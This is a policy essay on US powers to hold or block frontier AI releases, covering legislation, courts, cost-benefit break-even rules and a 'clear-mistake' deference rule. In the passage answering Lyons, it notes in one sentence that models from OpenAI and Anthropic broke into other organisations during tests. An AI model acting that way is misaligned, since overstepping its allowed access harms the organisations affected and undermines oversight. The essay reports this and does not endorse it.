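Anthropic said in June that it wanted the government to have blocking powers "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress". An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the October draft represents the framework's proposals, but the draft is much narrower. The June framework required imminent harm only for emergency remedies, while the draft requires it before the government can block a model at all. In a statement reprinted by the blogger Zvi, Anthony Cimino of Anthropic says the aim is for the Commerce Department to go to court "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment", which keeps the framework's reliance on evaluators.

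Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. This is plausible because the draft would bar every agency from suspending a model on its own, whereas the Fable 5 order took effect the day Anthropic received it. However, that order's legal basis was doubtful, so replacing it with a clear power might be a fair exchange, depending on how quickly a judge could act.

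### Mandatory tests without a veto

Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Such rules would not necessarily include a power to block a release. California's SB 53, for example, is mandatory, but its main sanction is a fine. To match Anthropic's June framework, a proposal would have to specify who may stop a model and what they must find before doing so.

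The Institute for Security and Technology examines a proposal that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate each model before release but would not let it block the model. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the institute points out that the testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. In its view, the other duties would get their force from liability for severe harm.

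Some people want regulators involved before a release but would not give them a veto. In Politico's *Why AI vetting is freaking people out*, published in May, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests an advisory role. She says it would have been better for the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to have early access to Mythos and help infrastructure companies prepare. She also warns that barriers to release do not address the risks of internal use, and may lengthen the time during which only the developer can study a model.

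Toner's proposal would work well when the government and the developer want the same thing, which is probably most of the time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who opposes mandatory approval, also supports voluntary testing by CAISI, because officials know things about adversaries and government systems that companies don't. But an adviser can't settle a dispute with a developer that has rejected its advice.

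*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several competing private organisations to certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Dean Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom, argues that one central regulator would adapt too slowly and that several private bodies could try different methods. He also favours regulating companies rather than individual models, since models now change almost every week. His proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but it rewards developers for joining by shielding them from the liability that the Institute for Security and Technology would use as a backstop. Anthropic takes the opposite view, that following a federal law should not in itself protect a developer from being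 sued.

### The case against a government veto

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Politico that America has mostly responded to problems in computing after they occur. On this view, a veto would break with a system that has served the country well. Chilson adds that laboratory tests can cover only a few of the ways people will use a general-purpose model, so government approval would create "a false sense of security".

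Lyons (2026) argues against licensing on economic grounds in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute. Established companies can afford compliance much more easily than start-ups, so a licence requirement protects them from competition. He is therefore not surprised that Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023, although he does not doubt that Altman is sincere about safety. He also argues that licensing would make products more alike, because developers would build them to satisfy the same rules. Lyons prefers self-policing backed by lawsuits, and points out that Anthropic restricted Mythos without any government order.

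The argument about start-ups is good against requiring a licence for every model, but weak against the FRONTIER Act's verification rules, which would apply only to companies with billions in revenue. The Mythos example shows that a developer can restrain itself, but others might not. Lyons wrote in May, before the public learned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations during tests. Lawsuits, like reputation, are a limited deterrent because a company can't lose more than it is worth.

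#### Political misuse

A president could use a veto to reward friends. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model tells its users. The think tank is critical of Trump, but its argument applies to any president.

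It nevertheless argues that the executive should have a temporary power to restrict models, and accepts that the Fable 5 order may have been legitimate. This combination is reasonable, because the examples are frightening in that officials could do all of this in secret, under powers that Congress never wrote for AI, and refusing to create a veto would leave those powers in place.

#### Prior restraint

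The First Amendment makes American courts especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government forbids speech before anyone has heard it. Thierer suggests that controls on model releases could violate the rule against prior restraint if safety standards start to govern what a model may output.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think an approval regime would probably survive a free speech challenge. Their main precedent is a case about Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as an academic project in the 1990s. Export rules required him to get a licence before publishing it. In 1999 an appeals court panel held that the rules unlawfully restrained his source code, which programmers read and discuss, but it did not extend the ruling to object code, which instructs a machine. Mark and Scher compare a model's weights to object code because people don't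 communicate ideas by discussing the trillions of individual numbers in them. They think protected speech probably does include training algorithms, which engineers read, and text that a person produces with a model's help.

Their argument is plausible, but the law is unsettled. The court later withdrew the Snuffle opinion, so it is not binding precedent. A judge might also decide that the public's right to receive a model's answers matters more than the form of the file. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

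Even if that happened, the law could survive if its procedure were careful enough. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a film censor must go to court promptly, prove that the film is unprotected, and hold it back only briefly in the meantime. If judges applied that test to models, Anthropic's court-first option would probably satisfy it. The FRONTIER Act would be less likely to, because a developer generally can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final one follows. Judges don't always require these procedures for rules that are unrelated to the content of speech, but a rule against giving instructions for weapons may not count as one.

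### Limits on the regulator

Most of the dangers of a veto have a procedural answer, though some answers are much better than others.

An expiry date keeps an emergency order from becoming permanent just because officials lose interest in it. The FRONTIER Act's limits of 45 and 90 days do this well. Published reasons help outsiders spot a pretext, so it is a serious gap that the Act does not require provisional orders to be published. The Atlantic Council proposes published criteria that Congress would write into law. These would help earlier in the process, because a developer could work out before a launch what might stop it.

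A duty to treat developers equally would have been the most useful protection in June, when officials shut down Fable 5 but left other models that could do the same things on sale. Anthropic proposes writing this duty into law. The FRONTIER Act doesn't include it, although a court might well find unexplained favouritism arbitrary. The duty needs an exception for real differences in safeguards. Otherwise, a developer with weak safeguards could demand the same treatment as a more careful rival.

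The Center for American Progress also wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override to apply whatever legal authority the government uses. Otherwise, an official could avoid the FRONTIER Act's limits by citing a different danger. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto, so overriding the president's own order would usually take a two-thirds majority. Congress could instead require its approval to extend an order beyond a few months, so that the restriction would end if Congress did nothing.

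An appeal has to be decided before the model's commercial life ends. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court must set a timetable within ten days, but the order normally stays in force during the case, and a developer may have to wait more than a month before it can sue. Anthropic's June option for emergencies seems better because the agency acts at once but its order lapses unless a judge confirms it, so neither a slow court nor a stubborn official can decide the matter by default.

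None of these rules would apply to an informal government request. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given it "the green light" for a broad launch. A law could at least require officials to disclose such requests to Congress. Otherwise they would have a strong incentive to avoid the new procedure by making informal requests instead.

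### When a court reviews the reviewer

A court that reviews an override has to judge both the developer's decision to release the model and the agency's decision to stop it. The outcome depends heavily on how much the court defers to each.

Suppose that the agency defers to the developer in 80 of 100 cases in which the developer is wrong, and the court then defers to the agency in 90 per cent of those. The mistake stands in 72 cases. American courts defer in a similar way when prisoners claim that their trial lawyers were incompetent. State courts presume that the lawyer's choices were reasonable, and a federal court can generally overturn the state court's ruling only if that ruling was itself unreasonable. The Supreme Court calls this review "doubly deferential", and prisoners rarely win.

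Courts mainly protect against wrongful blocks, because they may never review an agency's decision to allow a release. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges usually can't review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act likewise lets courts review orders against a model, but gives no recourse to a citizen who thinks the Secretary should have issued one.

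An override escapes close examination if the agency need not defer to the developer but the court defers to the agency. The FRONTIER Act would work roughly this way. The Secretary could reject the developer's assessment outright, while a judge would have to review a final order under the lenient arbitrary-and-capricious test, so a mistaken order would probably be upheld if the Secretary gave careful reasons for it.

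Even if a law tells the agency to defer to the developer, how much this protects the developer depends on how a court reviews the agency's decision. The court could ask whether the developer was so wrong that the agency was allowed to step in, or only whether the agency reasonably thought so. On the same evidence, a developer could win under the first question and lose under the second. Legislators who want to protect developers therefore need to specify which question the judge must answer.

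A judge who answers the first question has to assess the technical evidence herself. She can draw on *Universal Camera Corp. v. NLRB* (1951), in which a labour agency had rejected its own hearing examiner's findings. The Supreme Court said that the examiner's report was part of the evidence, and that the agency's case might look weaker if an impartial examiner who had heard the witnesses disagreed. For AI, the closest equivalent is an independent evaluator. If the evaluator and the agency both think a model is dangerous, the judge has good reason to keep her review short. If the evaluator thinks it is safe, the agency should have to explain what the evaluator missed.

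Cabined discretion would prevent the agency and the court from stopping a model because they disagreed with a qualified evaluator's finding that it was safe. That finding is useful evidence, but nobody could review the evaluator's judgement when it favoured release. In the disputed release, it would be better to let the evaluator trigger a hold of a few days while the agency arranged the test. The agency would then have to lift the hold or give a judge its evidence, including any disagreement from the evaluator.

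## The costs of blocking wrongly and releasing wrongly

Even if the test finds nothing wrong, a hold of a few days makes customers wait for the product and the developer lose sales. But if the regulator allows the release and the patch fails, people may die. With the same evidence, she can catch more dangerous releases only by also stopping more safe ones, so she needs a way to compare the two mistakes.

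### The break-even rule

The simplest comparison uses four quantities. Let p be the chance that a release causes a particular harm, H the size of that harm, a the share of it that a hold would avert, and D the cost of the delay. On average, a hold prevents harm worth p × a × H, so it is worth its cost when

p × a × H > D

Dividing both sides by aH gives the break-even chance, D / (aH). If p is above that figure, the regulator should hold the release.

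In an invented example, a hold costs $2 billion and would avert half the harm. The break-even probability of harm is then 4 per cent for a harm of $100 billion (2 ÷ 50) and 0.4 per cent for a harm of $1 trillion (2 ÷ 500). For a harm of $1 billion, the damage threshold in the FRONTIER Act, the hold could save at most $500 million, so it would not be worth its cost even if the harm were certain.

To include deaths in the costs, the regulator has to put a money value on them. US agencies have done this for decades, though many people find it distasteful. At $10 million per death, which is close to the figures they have used, an attack that kills 10,000 people is a loss of $100 billion.

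American civil courts normally ask only whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. Kaplow (2012) argues in *Burden of Proof* that this makes little sense for decisions about future conduct, because it ignores how much is at stake. A doctor may prescribe a cheap, safe treatment to a patient who probably doesn't need it, but wants to be nearly certain before ordering a dangerous one. Likewise, an examiner should be surer of a driver's ability before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before granting an ordinary licence.

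Kaplow's reasoning leads to the same rule. Suppose an activity has a benefit B and a probability p of causing harm H. A ban saves H − B if the activity is harmful and loses B if it is harmless, so the ban is worthwhile when p(H − B) > (1 − p)B. This simplifies to pH > B, the break-even rule for a ban that prevents all the harm and loses all the benefit.

### When the test makes mistakes

The regulator has to estimate p from test results. Suppose 2 per cent of releases are dangerous, meaning they would cause the $100 billion harm, and a test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. Among 1,000 releases, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has about a 14 per cent chance of being dangerous (16 ÷ 114).

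Only one in seven flagged models would be unsafe, but that is well above the 4 per cent break-even chance, so the regulator should hold every flagged model. The 114 holds would cost $228 billion and avert $800 billion of harm.

If the test flagged half the safe models instead, there would be 490 false alarms, and a flagged model would be dangerous only about 3 per cent of the time (16 ÷ 506). The holds would cost $1,012 billion to avert the same $800 billion in harm. The regulator would do better to ignore the test, even though it would catch as many dangerous models as before.

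The probability that a flagged model is dangerous depends partly on the base rate, meaning how common dangerous models are. A test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models therefore does not make a flagged model 80 per cent likely to be dangerous. Kaplow notes that some lawyers are uneasy about using base rates, but that nobody would accept a doctor who ignored them. For frontier models, however, both the base rate and the error rates of most tests are guesses.

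The base rate also affects who has to produce evidence. An untested model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the harm would be $100 billion, the break-even chance is 4 per cent, so the model can be released unless somebody finds a reason to stop it. If the harm would be $1 trillion, the break-even chance falls to 0.4 per cent, and the model has to wait for evidence that it is safe enough.

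Passing the first test wouldn't quite justify releasing the model, because a model that passes still has about a 0.45 per cent chance of being dangerous (4 ÷ 886). The developer would need a better test. One that caught 90 per cent of dangerous models would lower that chance to about 0.23 per cent. For very large harms, the rule therefore works much like an approval regime.

### How likely a harm is and how sure anyone is of that

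A regulator can be nearly certain that a model's risk exceeds the break-even chance while expecting that nothing bad will happen. Similarly, the chance of rolling a six with a fair die is certainly above 4 per cent, although a six probably won't come up.

A legislature that sets a "more likely than not" standard of proof has to specify whether the regulator must prove that the model will cause harm or only that the risk of harm exceeds some threshold. If a regulator is 95 per cent confident that the chance of harm lies between 5 and 10 per cent, she can easily prove that the risk is more likely than not above 4 per cent, but she cannot prove that the model will more likely than not cause the harm.

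Requiring the regulator to be confident about the risk can also prevent a worthwhile hold. She might think there is a 90 per cent chance that the safeguards are sound and the risk is 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that they have a serious flaw and the risk is 40 per cent. Her average estimate is then 4.9 per cent (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40), which is above the break-even chance, so a hold is worthwhile. Yet she is 90 per cent sure that the true risk is below the break-even chance, so she could not justify the hold if she had to show that the risk was probably above it. Legislators may still want that requirement to restrain officials, but it will allow some releases that a comparison of expected losses would block.

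### What waiting can teach

The value of a hold depends a good deal on what people learn during it. Arrow and Fisher examined this problem for wilderness in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Developing a valley can't be undone, so people who expect to learn more about what it is worth have an extra reason to leave it alone for now. Economists call this extra value of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

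The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Say that publication would bring benefits of $10 billion but has a 5 per cent chance of causing a harm of $100 billion. Publishing today is worth $5 billion on average (10 − 5), so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours it. Now compare this with a delay that costs $2 billion:

- If nobody learns anything during the delay, publishing afterwards is worth only $3 billion, and the delay was a waste.
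- If the delay reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous, there is a 95 per cent chance of publishing safely for a gain of $8 billion and a 5 per cent chance of not publishing at all. Waiting is then worth $7.6 billion, which beats publishing today.

The developer can withdraw a hosted model, so a hold averts only the harm that would happen before anyone noticed the problem and shut the model down. If this reduces *a*, the share of the harm that a hold averts, from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance of a $100 billion harm at which a hold breaks even rises from 4 to 20 per cent.

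Sometimes a regulator learns very little by waiting, because the information arrives only after release. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses activities of this kind, where reversing a decision is possible but costly. Frontier models partly fit this description. For instance, METR relied on months of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 when it judged that model's risk. A staged release is a sensible compromise, since the developer can learn from a small group of users while it is still easy to stop. However, it won't reveal much about attackers if the first users are all carefully vetted.

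### Rivals, defenders and milder restrictions

Holding one release averts less harm if attackers can use a rival's model instead. If they could replace three-quarters of the held model's help, a would fall from 0.5 to 0.125 and the break-even chance for a $100 billion harm would rise to 16 per cent. The order against Fable 5 had this problem because it left on sale other models that, by Anthropic's account, could find the same vulnerabilities.

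A hold on all the leading American developers would remove most of these substitutes, but not the foreign ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. One way they follow is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If American developers held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to leave the true gap about the same, or perhaps widen it.

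That is a good answer to the fear that any delay gives China the lead. It is less reassuring about losing customers, because they can buy only what is on sale. With a six-month delay, the best American model on the market might at first be little better than the best Chinese one. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose money but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

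D also has to include the harm the model would have prevented. If a model can find software flaws, companies can use it to repair their own systems, and a hold leaves those flaws open for longer. If defenders would have prevented $1 billion of damage during the hold, the cost of the hold rises from $2 billion to $3 billion, and the break-even chance for a $100 billion harm rises from 4 to 6 per cent.

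A milder restriction is often better value. If limiting access to vetted customers costs $1 billion and averts 45 per cent of the harm, it is worthwhile once p exceeds about 2.2 per cent (1 ÷ 45). The full hold costs $2 billion and averts 50 per cent. Moving from the restriction to the hold therefore costs another $1 billion but averts only another 5 per cent of the harm, so it is worthwhile only when p exceeds 20 per cent (1 ÷ 5). A regulator who compared the full hold only with an unrestricted release would order the hold far too often.

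### Estimates of the cost of delay

Most public estimates of what a delay costs give a number of months or a qualitative description rather than a dollar figure. The best-known argument comes from *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Dean Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball argues that developers recoup a significant part of a frontier model's enormous training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Every week of delay therefore shortens the period when the model makes most of its money.

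Ball also argued that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies the government might approve. He predicted that the government's approach would "break the AI industry within three to six months", according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. He had an interest in the matter because he was about to join OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 was then in limited release at the government's request, though he said the views were his own. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* describes his job there as building a team on frontier AI policy.

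His prediction never got a proper test, because Fable 5 returned five days after the essay and the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch a week later. The argument about recouping costs persuasively explains why the first weeks matter most to a developer. But a developer's lost revenue differs from D, because a customer who can't buy the new model may keep paying for the old one or buy from a rival. Society loses the extra value of the better model while it is unavailable, and over time it may also lose models that investors decline to fund. Kaplow argues that the prospect of refusal discourages investment in drugs and building projects, including good ones.

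Unpredictable delays are worse for investment than delays of a known length. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". A developer that knows it will wait 30 days can plan its launch and spending around the delay.

The length of a review still matters. An early draft of President Trump's June order allowed reviews of up to 90 days, which the final version cut to 30. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* calls 90 days "more than an entire product cycle". That seems extreme, though 90 days is more than half of the five months Anthropic took to go from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2.

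Anthropic's own delays give some idea of what a developer loses by waiting. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay. Nobody outside the company can check the original schedule.

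Much of the harm to a developer comes from the delay itself. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Competitive pressure may be why Anthropic promised to wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, but, according to Tech Trenches, wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. When all developers must wait, each loses less ground to its rivals, but users may be worse off because they can't turn to another developer.

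### Getting the developer to look

Developers decide how much evidence to collect, so a regulator who mechanically applied the break-even rule to whatever evidence was available would give them a reason not to test. With a base rate of 2 per cent and a break-even chance of 4 per cent, a developer that runs no tests is free to release its model, while one that runs the test risks a flag that would block the release.

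Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) model this problem mathematically in *Regulation with Experimentation*. A firm pays for tests before launch, and everyone uses the results to update a shared estimate of the chance that the product is good. More information arrives after launch. Under the ideal plan, the firm gives up if the estimate falls too low, launches once it is high enough, and withdraws the product if later news pushes the estimate below a level between those two. An unregulated firm in this model launches at once without testing and never withdraws, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad.

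Real developers do test, partly because customers and reputations matter, but the model is useful for comparing remedies. A regulator can control approval, order withdrawals, or make the firm pay for damage. Henry and colleagues find that the best mix depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If that benefit is small, the firm spends too much on testing poor prospects, because it gains from an approval but doesn't bear the loss from a bad product. Liability discourages such spending. If the benefit is large, the firm earns too little of the total and gives up too early. The regulator should then require less evidence before approval, tolerate more bad news before ordering a withdrawal, and not add liability.

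A new AI model may well benefit the public far more than it earns its developer, which seems to favour a lenient regulator. But the main version of Henry and colleagues' model assumes that a bad product does damage at a steady rate and that withdrawing it stops the damage. A single catastrophe does its damage all at once, and nobody can withdraw published weights. Henry and colleagues also point out that the lenient certification of aircraft fits their results, but the 737 MAX crashes make that weak support for leniency.

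Carpenter and Ezell suggest another reason approval may encourage firms to behave well. A drug company makes most of its profit from its newest products, so it wants to keep the regulator's trust for the next application. Frontier developers release new models even more often and would have a similar reason to run honest tests. Carpenter and Ezell also note that the main cost of approval is the required experiments, not the agency's decision. Cutting the time officials spend reviewing the results would therefore save less than it appears to.

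Officials also have their own incentives. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) describes a regulator who, because she expects others to judge her later, limits or delays approvals even when she isn't waiting for new information. Everyone would see a catastrophe that followed her approval, but few people would notice a medicine or software fix that came three months late.

An official may also have motives other than safety. Kaplow says that a high evidence threshold can be especially valuable where a government might use the legal system against its opponents. But those cases are hard to identify in advance, and a high threshold for every case lets more harm through. For frontier models, published reasons and equal treatment of similar developers seem to protect against spite while letting less harm through than a much higher threshold for every hold.

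### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Carpenter and Ezell describe the harms from frontier AI as Knightian uncertainty, in which people can't assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes. If they are right, the break-even rule requires numbers that nobody has. For the same hold, the break-even chance is 40 per cent if the harm is $10 billion and 0.04 per cent if it is $10 trillion. If reasonable experts disagree that widely about H, and at least as widely about p, an official can pick the figures that give the answer she wanted.

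This is a serious objection to letting the formula make the decision, but a less serious one to doing the calculation. A regulator who refuses to write down p and H still has to decide, and her decision implies estimates of both that nobody can examine. Sometimes the calculation also settles the matter despite the uncertainty, for example when a hold costs more than the largest harm it could plausibly avert. The government could reduce the temptation to adjust the figures by publishing its values for H and its base rates before any dispute arises, and by using them for every developer.

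The disputed release is one of the harder cases. Under the earlier figures, the patch has a 30 per cent chance of failing, and a failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 10,000 deaths. That makes p 0.03 per cent and, with H at $100 billion, the expected harm $30 million. If three weeks of testing and repairs would avert 90 per cent of that harm, the hold is worth at most $27 million. Delaying a frontier model for three weeks almost certainly costs more.

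The developer could instead launch on time and set its classifiers to refuse most questions about advanced biology until the tests are finished. If this averted as much harm as the hold and cost $10 million in lost use, it would be well worth doing. But if the attack could kill a million people, the same calculation gives $2.7 billion of averted harm, enough to justify a hold that costs $2 billion. The two sides would then be arguing about how bad the worst attack could be, which testing the patch could not settle.

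## The clear-mistake rule

A regulator and a developer may disagree about something that testing can't settle, such as how bad the worst attack could be. Under a clear-mistake rule, the regulator may then override the developer's decision to release the model only if no competent assessor could have approved the release.

### Thayer's rule for judges

The clear-mistake rule comes from James Bradley Thayer, a professor at Harvard Law School. In the late nineteenth century, conservative lawyers wanted American courts to strike down new economic regulations. Thayer replied in *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law* (1893) that judges may disregard a statute only if the legislators have made a mistake "so clear that it is not open to rational question". A judge who thought a law unconstitutional would therefore still have to uphold it if other sensible people could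 read the constitution differently.

Thayer gave several reasons for the rule. The constitution lets the legislature judge first whether a law is constitutional, since it can't pass one without deciding that it has the power to do so. The constitution also has more than one sensible reading, and Thayer thought it left the choice to the legislature, so that "whatever choice is rational is constitutional". Finally, he wanted the public to understand how much harm legislators could do and to hold them responsible for it, because he didn't think courts could do much to save a people from ruin.

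Thayer's rule influenced several Supreme Court justices, including Oliver Wendell Holmes and Felix Frankfurter, but historians and lawyers still argue about whether judges ever followed it. A related formula says that a court may strike down a law only if it is unconstitutional beyond reasonable doubt. Sanders (2026) finds this formula largely absent from court decisions and suggests that it may not be a standard at all.

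American courts still use something close to Thayer's test when they review ordinary economic laws. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The justices thought the requirement might be needless and wasteful in many cases, but they upheld it because they could imagine reasons why a legislature might have wanted it. If a regulator deferred to developers that much, it would hardly ever override a decision to release a model.

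### How it differs from clear error and from near certainty

A clear-mistake rule demands more than the clear-error test, under which an appeal court's firm conviction is enough.

The clear-mistake rule concerns the range of views that competent people could hold, while a standard of proof concerns how sure the decision-maker is. The rule is easy to confuse with a high standard of proof, and the encyclopedia entry *Thayer, James Bradley (1831–1902)* even describes Thayer's test in terms of reasonable doubt.

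A regulator who is 97 per cent sure that a model's safeguards will fail would meet a 95 per cent standard of proof. Under a clear-mistake rule, however, she still could not override the developer's decision to release the model if a few able assessors had studied the same evidence and honestly thought the safeguards would hold.

A release can also be a clear mistake when the regulator thinks the model is probably safe. Suppose a developer releases a frontier model without testing it for biological misuse at all. The regulator thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, so she would fail almost any standard for proving that it is. The release is still a clear mistake, because no competent assessor would have released the model untested.

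### The nearest proposals for AI

Nobody seems to have proposed Thayer's clear-mistake rule for AI releases under that name. The closest provision is probably "cabined discretion", the option in Anthropic's June framework that would stop an agency from acting on its own view of the risk. But the developer would lose this protection as soon as the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under the clear-mistake rule, the developer could release the model despite one evaluator's dissent if other competent people agreed with the decision.

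Anthropic's draft bill sets a high bar in another way, by requiring an imminent risk, but it doesn't require the judge to defer to the developer about whether that risk exists. The FRONTIER Act includes a lenient test of reasonableness, but that test applies when a court reviews the Secretary's order, not when the Secretary reviews the developer's decision to release a model.

### The argument for the rule

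A supporter of the rule could argue from four premises:

- Developers know more about their models than regulators do.
- Regulators who can block releases will often do so by mistake or for political reasons.
- The mistakes most worth stopping are plain ones.
- Lawsuits and later withdrawal will deal with the rest.

If all of these are true, a regulator who stops only clear mistakes will block most of the worst releases and very few of the good ones.

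Developers do know more than regulators, but Thayer didn't base his case for deference on knowledge. He wanted judges to defer to legislators even though judges usually know more constitutional law. The case for deferring to AI developers has to rest on their knowledge, which is a weak basis for it. Developers can give regulators most of what they know, and the rule protects developers whether or not they have used their knowledge. A company that tested its model for a week could get the same protection as one that tested for three months, as long as some competent person would have accepted the shorter test.

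The events of 2026 support the fear that regulators will act politically. Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting, asks whether officials would have issued a similar order if someone had called them about a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 instead of Fable 5. In July the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew what had made the restricted models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* points out that the administration's published policy gave Anthropic every reason to think it could release Fable 5. But the company's ongoing fight with the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk was a commonsense reason to expect otherwise.

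But politics can also stop a regulator from acting when it should. In June 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency told a court that parts of its asbestos ban might go further than necessary, and that it planned to spend about 30 months rewriting the rules. It dropped the plan in July after an outcry, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban* (2025), and said that the previous administration had done too little to protect workers. A clear-mistake rule would protect companies from an overeager regulator, but it would not protect the public when a regulator fails to act.

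The premise about plain mistakes is the weakest. How plain a mistake is depends on the evidence, and there is no reason to expect plainer mistakes to do more harm. A developer that forgets to switch on a classifier for an afternoon has made a plain mistake that may hurt nobody, while a decision that experts disagree about could kill a million people.

The last section's invented example of 1,000 releases shows how strong an assumption the premise is. Holding every model that fails the better of the two tests brings a net gain of $572 billion. If the regulator holds only clear mistakes and never stops a safe model, she gains $48 billion for each release she holds. The clear-mistake rule therefore does better only if at least 12 of the 20 dangerous releases are clear mistakes.

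With the worse test, which flags half of all safe models, holding every flagged model loses $212 billion. The clear-mistake rule then does better even if the regulator never finds a clear mistake. So the rule makes most sense where the regulator's evidence is so poor that using it would do more harm than good. That may be true of some tests today, which is a reason to improve them, but it would not justify keeping the rule once they have improved.

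Lawsuits and withdrawal both have a mixed record. Lawsuits drove Johns-Manville, once the largest American maker of asbestos products, to file for bankruptcy in 1982. But many of the people who sued had breathed in the fibres decades earlier, and the fund that took over their claims could pay only a small part of the claims' value.

Withdrawing a hosted model works well if someone has the power to order it. But a competent assessor might also defend a developer's decision to keep selling a model after a worrying report. Unless legislators set a lower bar for withdrawing a model than for blocking its release, the clear-mistake rule that allowed a doubtful model's release will also help keep it on the market.

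### A company is not a legislature

Thayer asked judges to defer to legislators, whom voters had chosen and could remove. An AI company's executives are not elected. The people who might die in an attack can't vote them out, and most of those people will never have agreed to the company's terms of service.

A supporter of the rule can reply that Thayer distinguished between finding the true meaning of a text and deciding whether someone else's conduct is permissible, and that he included the acts of an "individual" in the second category. Courts already judge some private professionals this way. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), an English doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

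That is about as close to a clear-mistake rule for experts as the law gets, but it mostly applies to doctors whose patients have agreed to treatment. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors can't rely on it when deciding which risks to mention. They must tell patients about any material risk, because it is for the patient to decide whether to accept it. By the same reasoning, a developer's staff may deserve respect for their technical methods, but not for their view of how much risk other people should accept.

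The developer's ordinary freedom to sell what it makes doesn't justify the rule either, because under the rule the government would lose even if it convinced most competent people.

Thayer's reasons support deferring to Congress about AI, rather than to Anthropic or OpenAI. If Congress passed a law that allowed an agency to block dangerous models, a judge who followed Thayer would uphold that law unless it was plainly unconstitutional.

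### When nobody can tell whether the decision was wrong

The rule has a worse problem when testers can't confirm or rule out a risk. Competent people will then disagree about whether to release the model, so the release can't be a clear mistake and the regulator can't override it. As a result, the rule protects developers most when their models are poorly understood.

If the clear-mistake rule requires a regulator to show that the model itself is dangerous, it gives developers a reason to avoid testing. Suppose two companies have identical models. One tries 1,000 attacks on its model's safeguards, finds 30 that work and can't block them. If it releases the model anyway, a regulator may well be able to show a clear mistake. The other company runs no attacks, so it has no failures to explain and is less likely to be overridden.

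The best reply is that a decision can be mistaken because of its reasoning or missing evidence, not only because of its outcome. A competent assessor may not know whether an untested model is dangerous, but she knows that someone should have tested it. On this version of the rule, the regulator could override the second company's decision. English law changed its test for medical negligence in a similar way. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords said that a court may reject even a respectable body of expert opinion if it has no logical basis, although the judges expected this to be rare.

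This reply preserves much of the rule, which would still apply to a developer that ignored its own test results, skipped an obvious test, or reached a conclusion that didn't follow from its evidence. The regulator could establish any of these mistakes from documents, without predicting a catastrophe.

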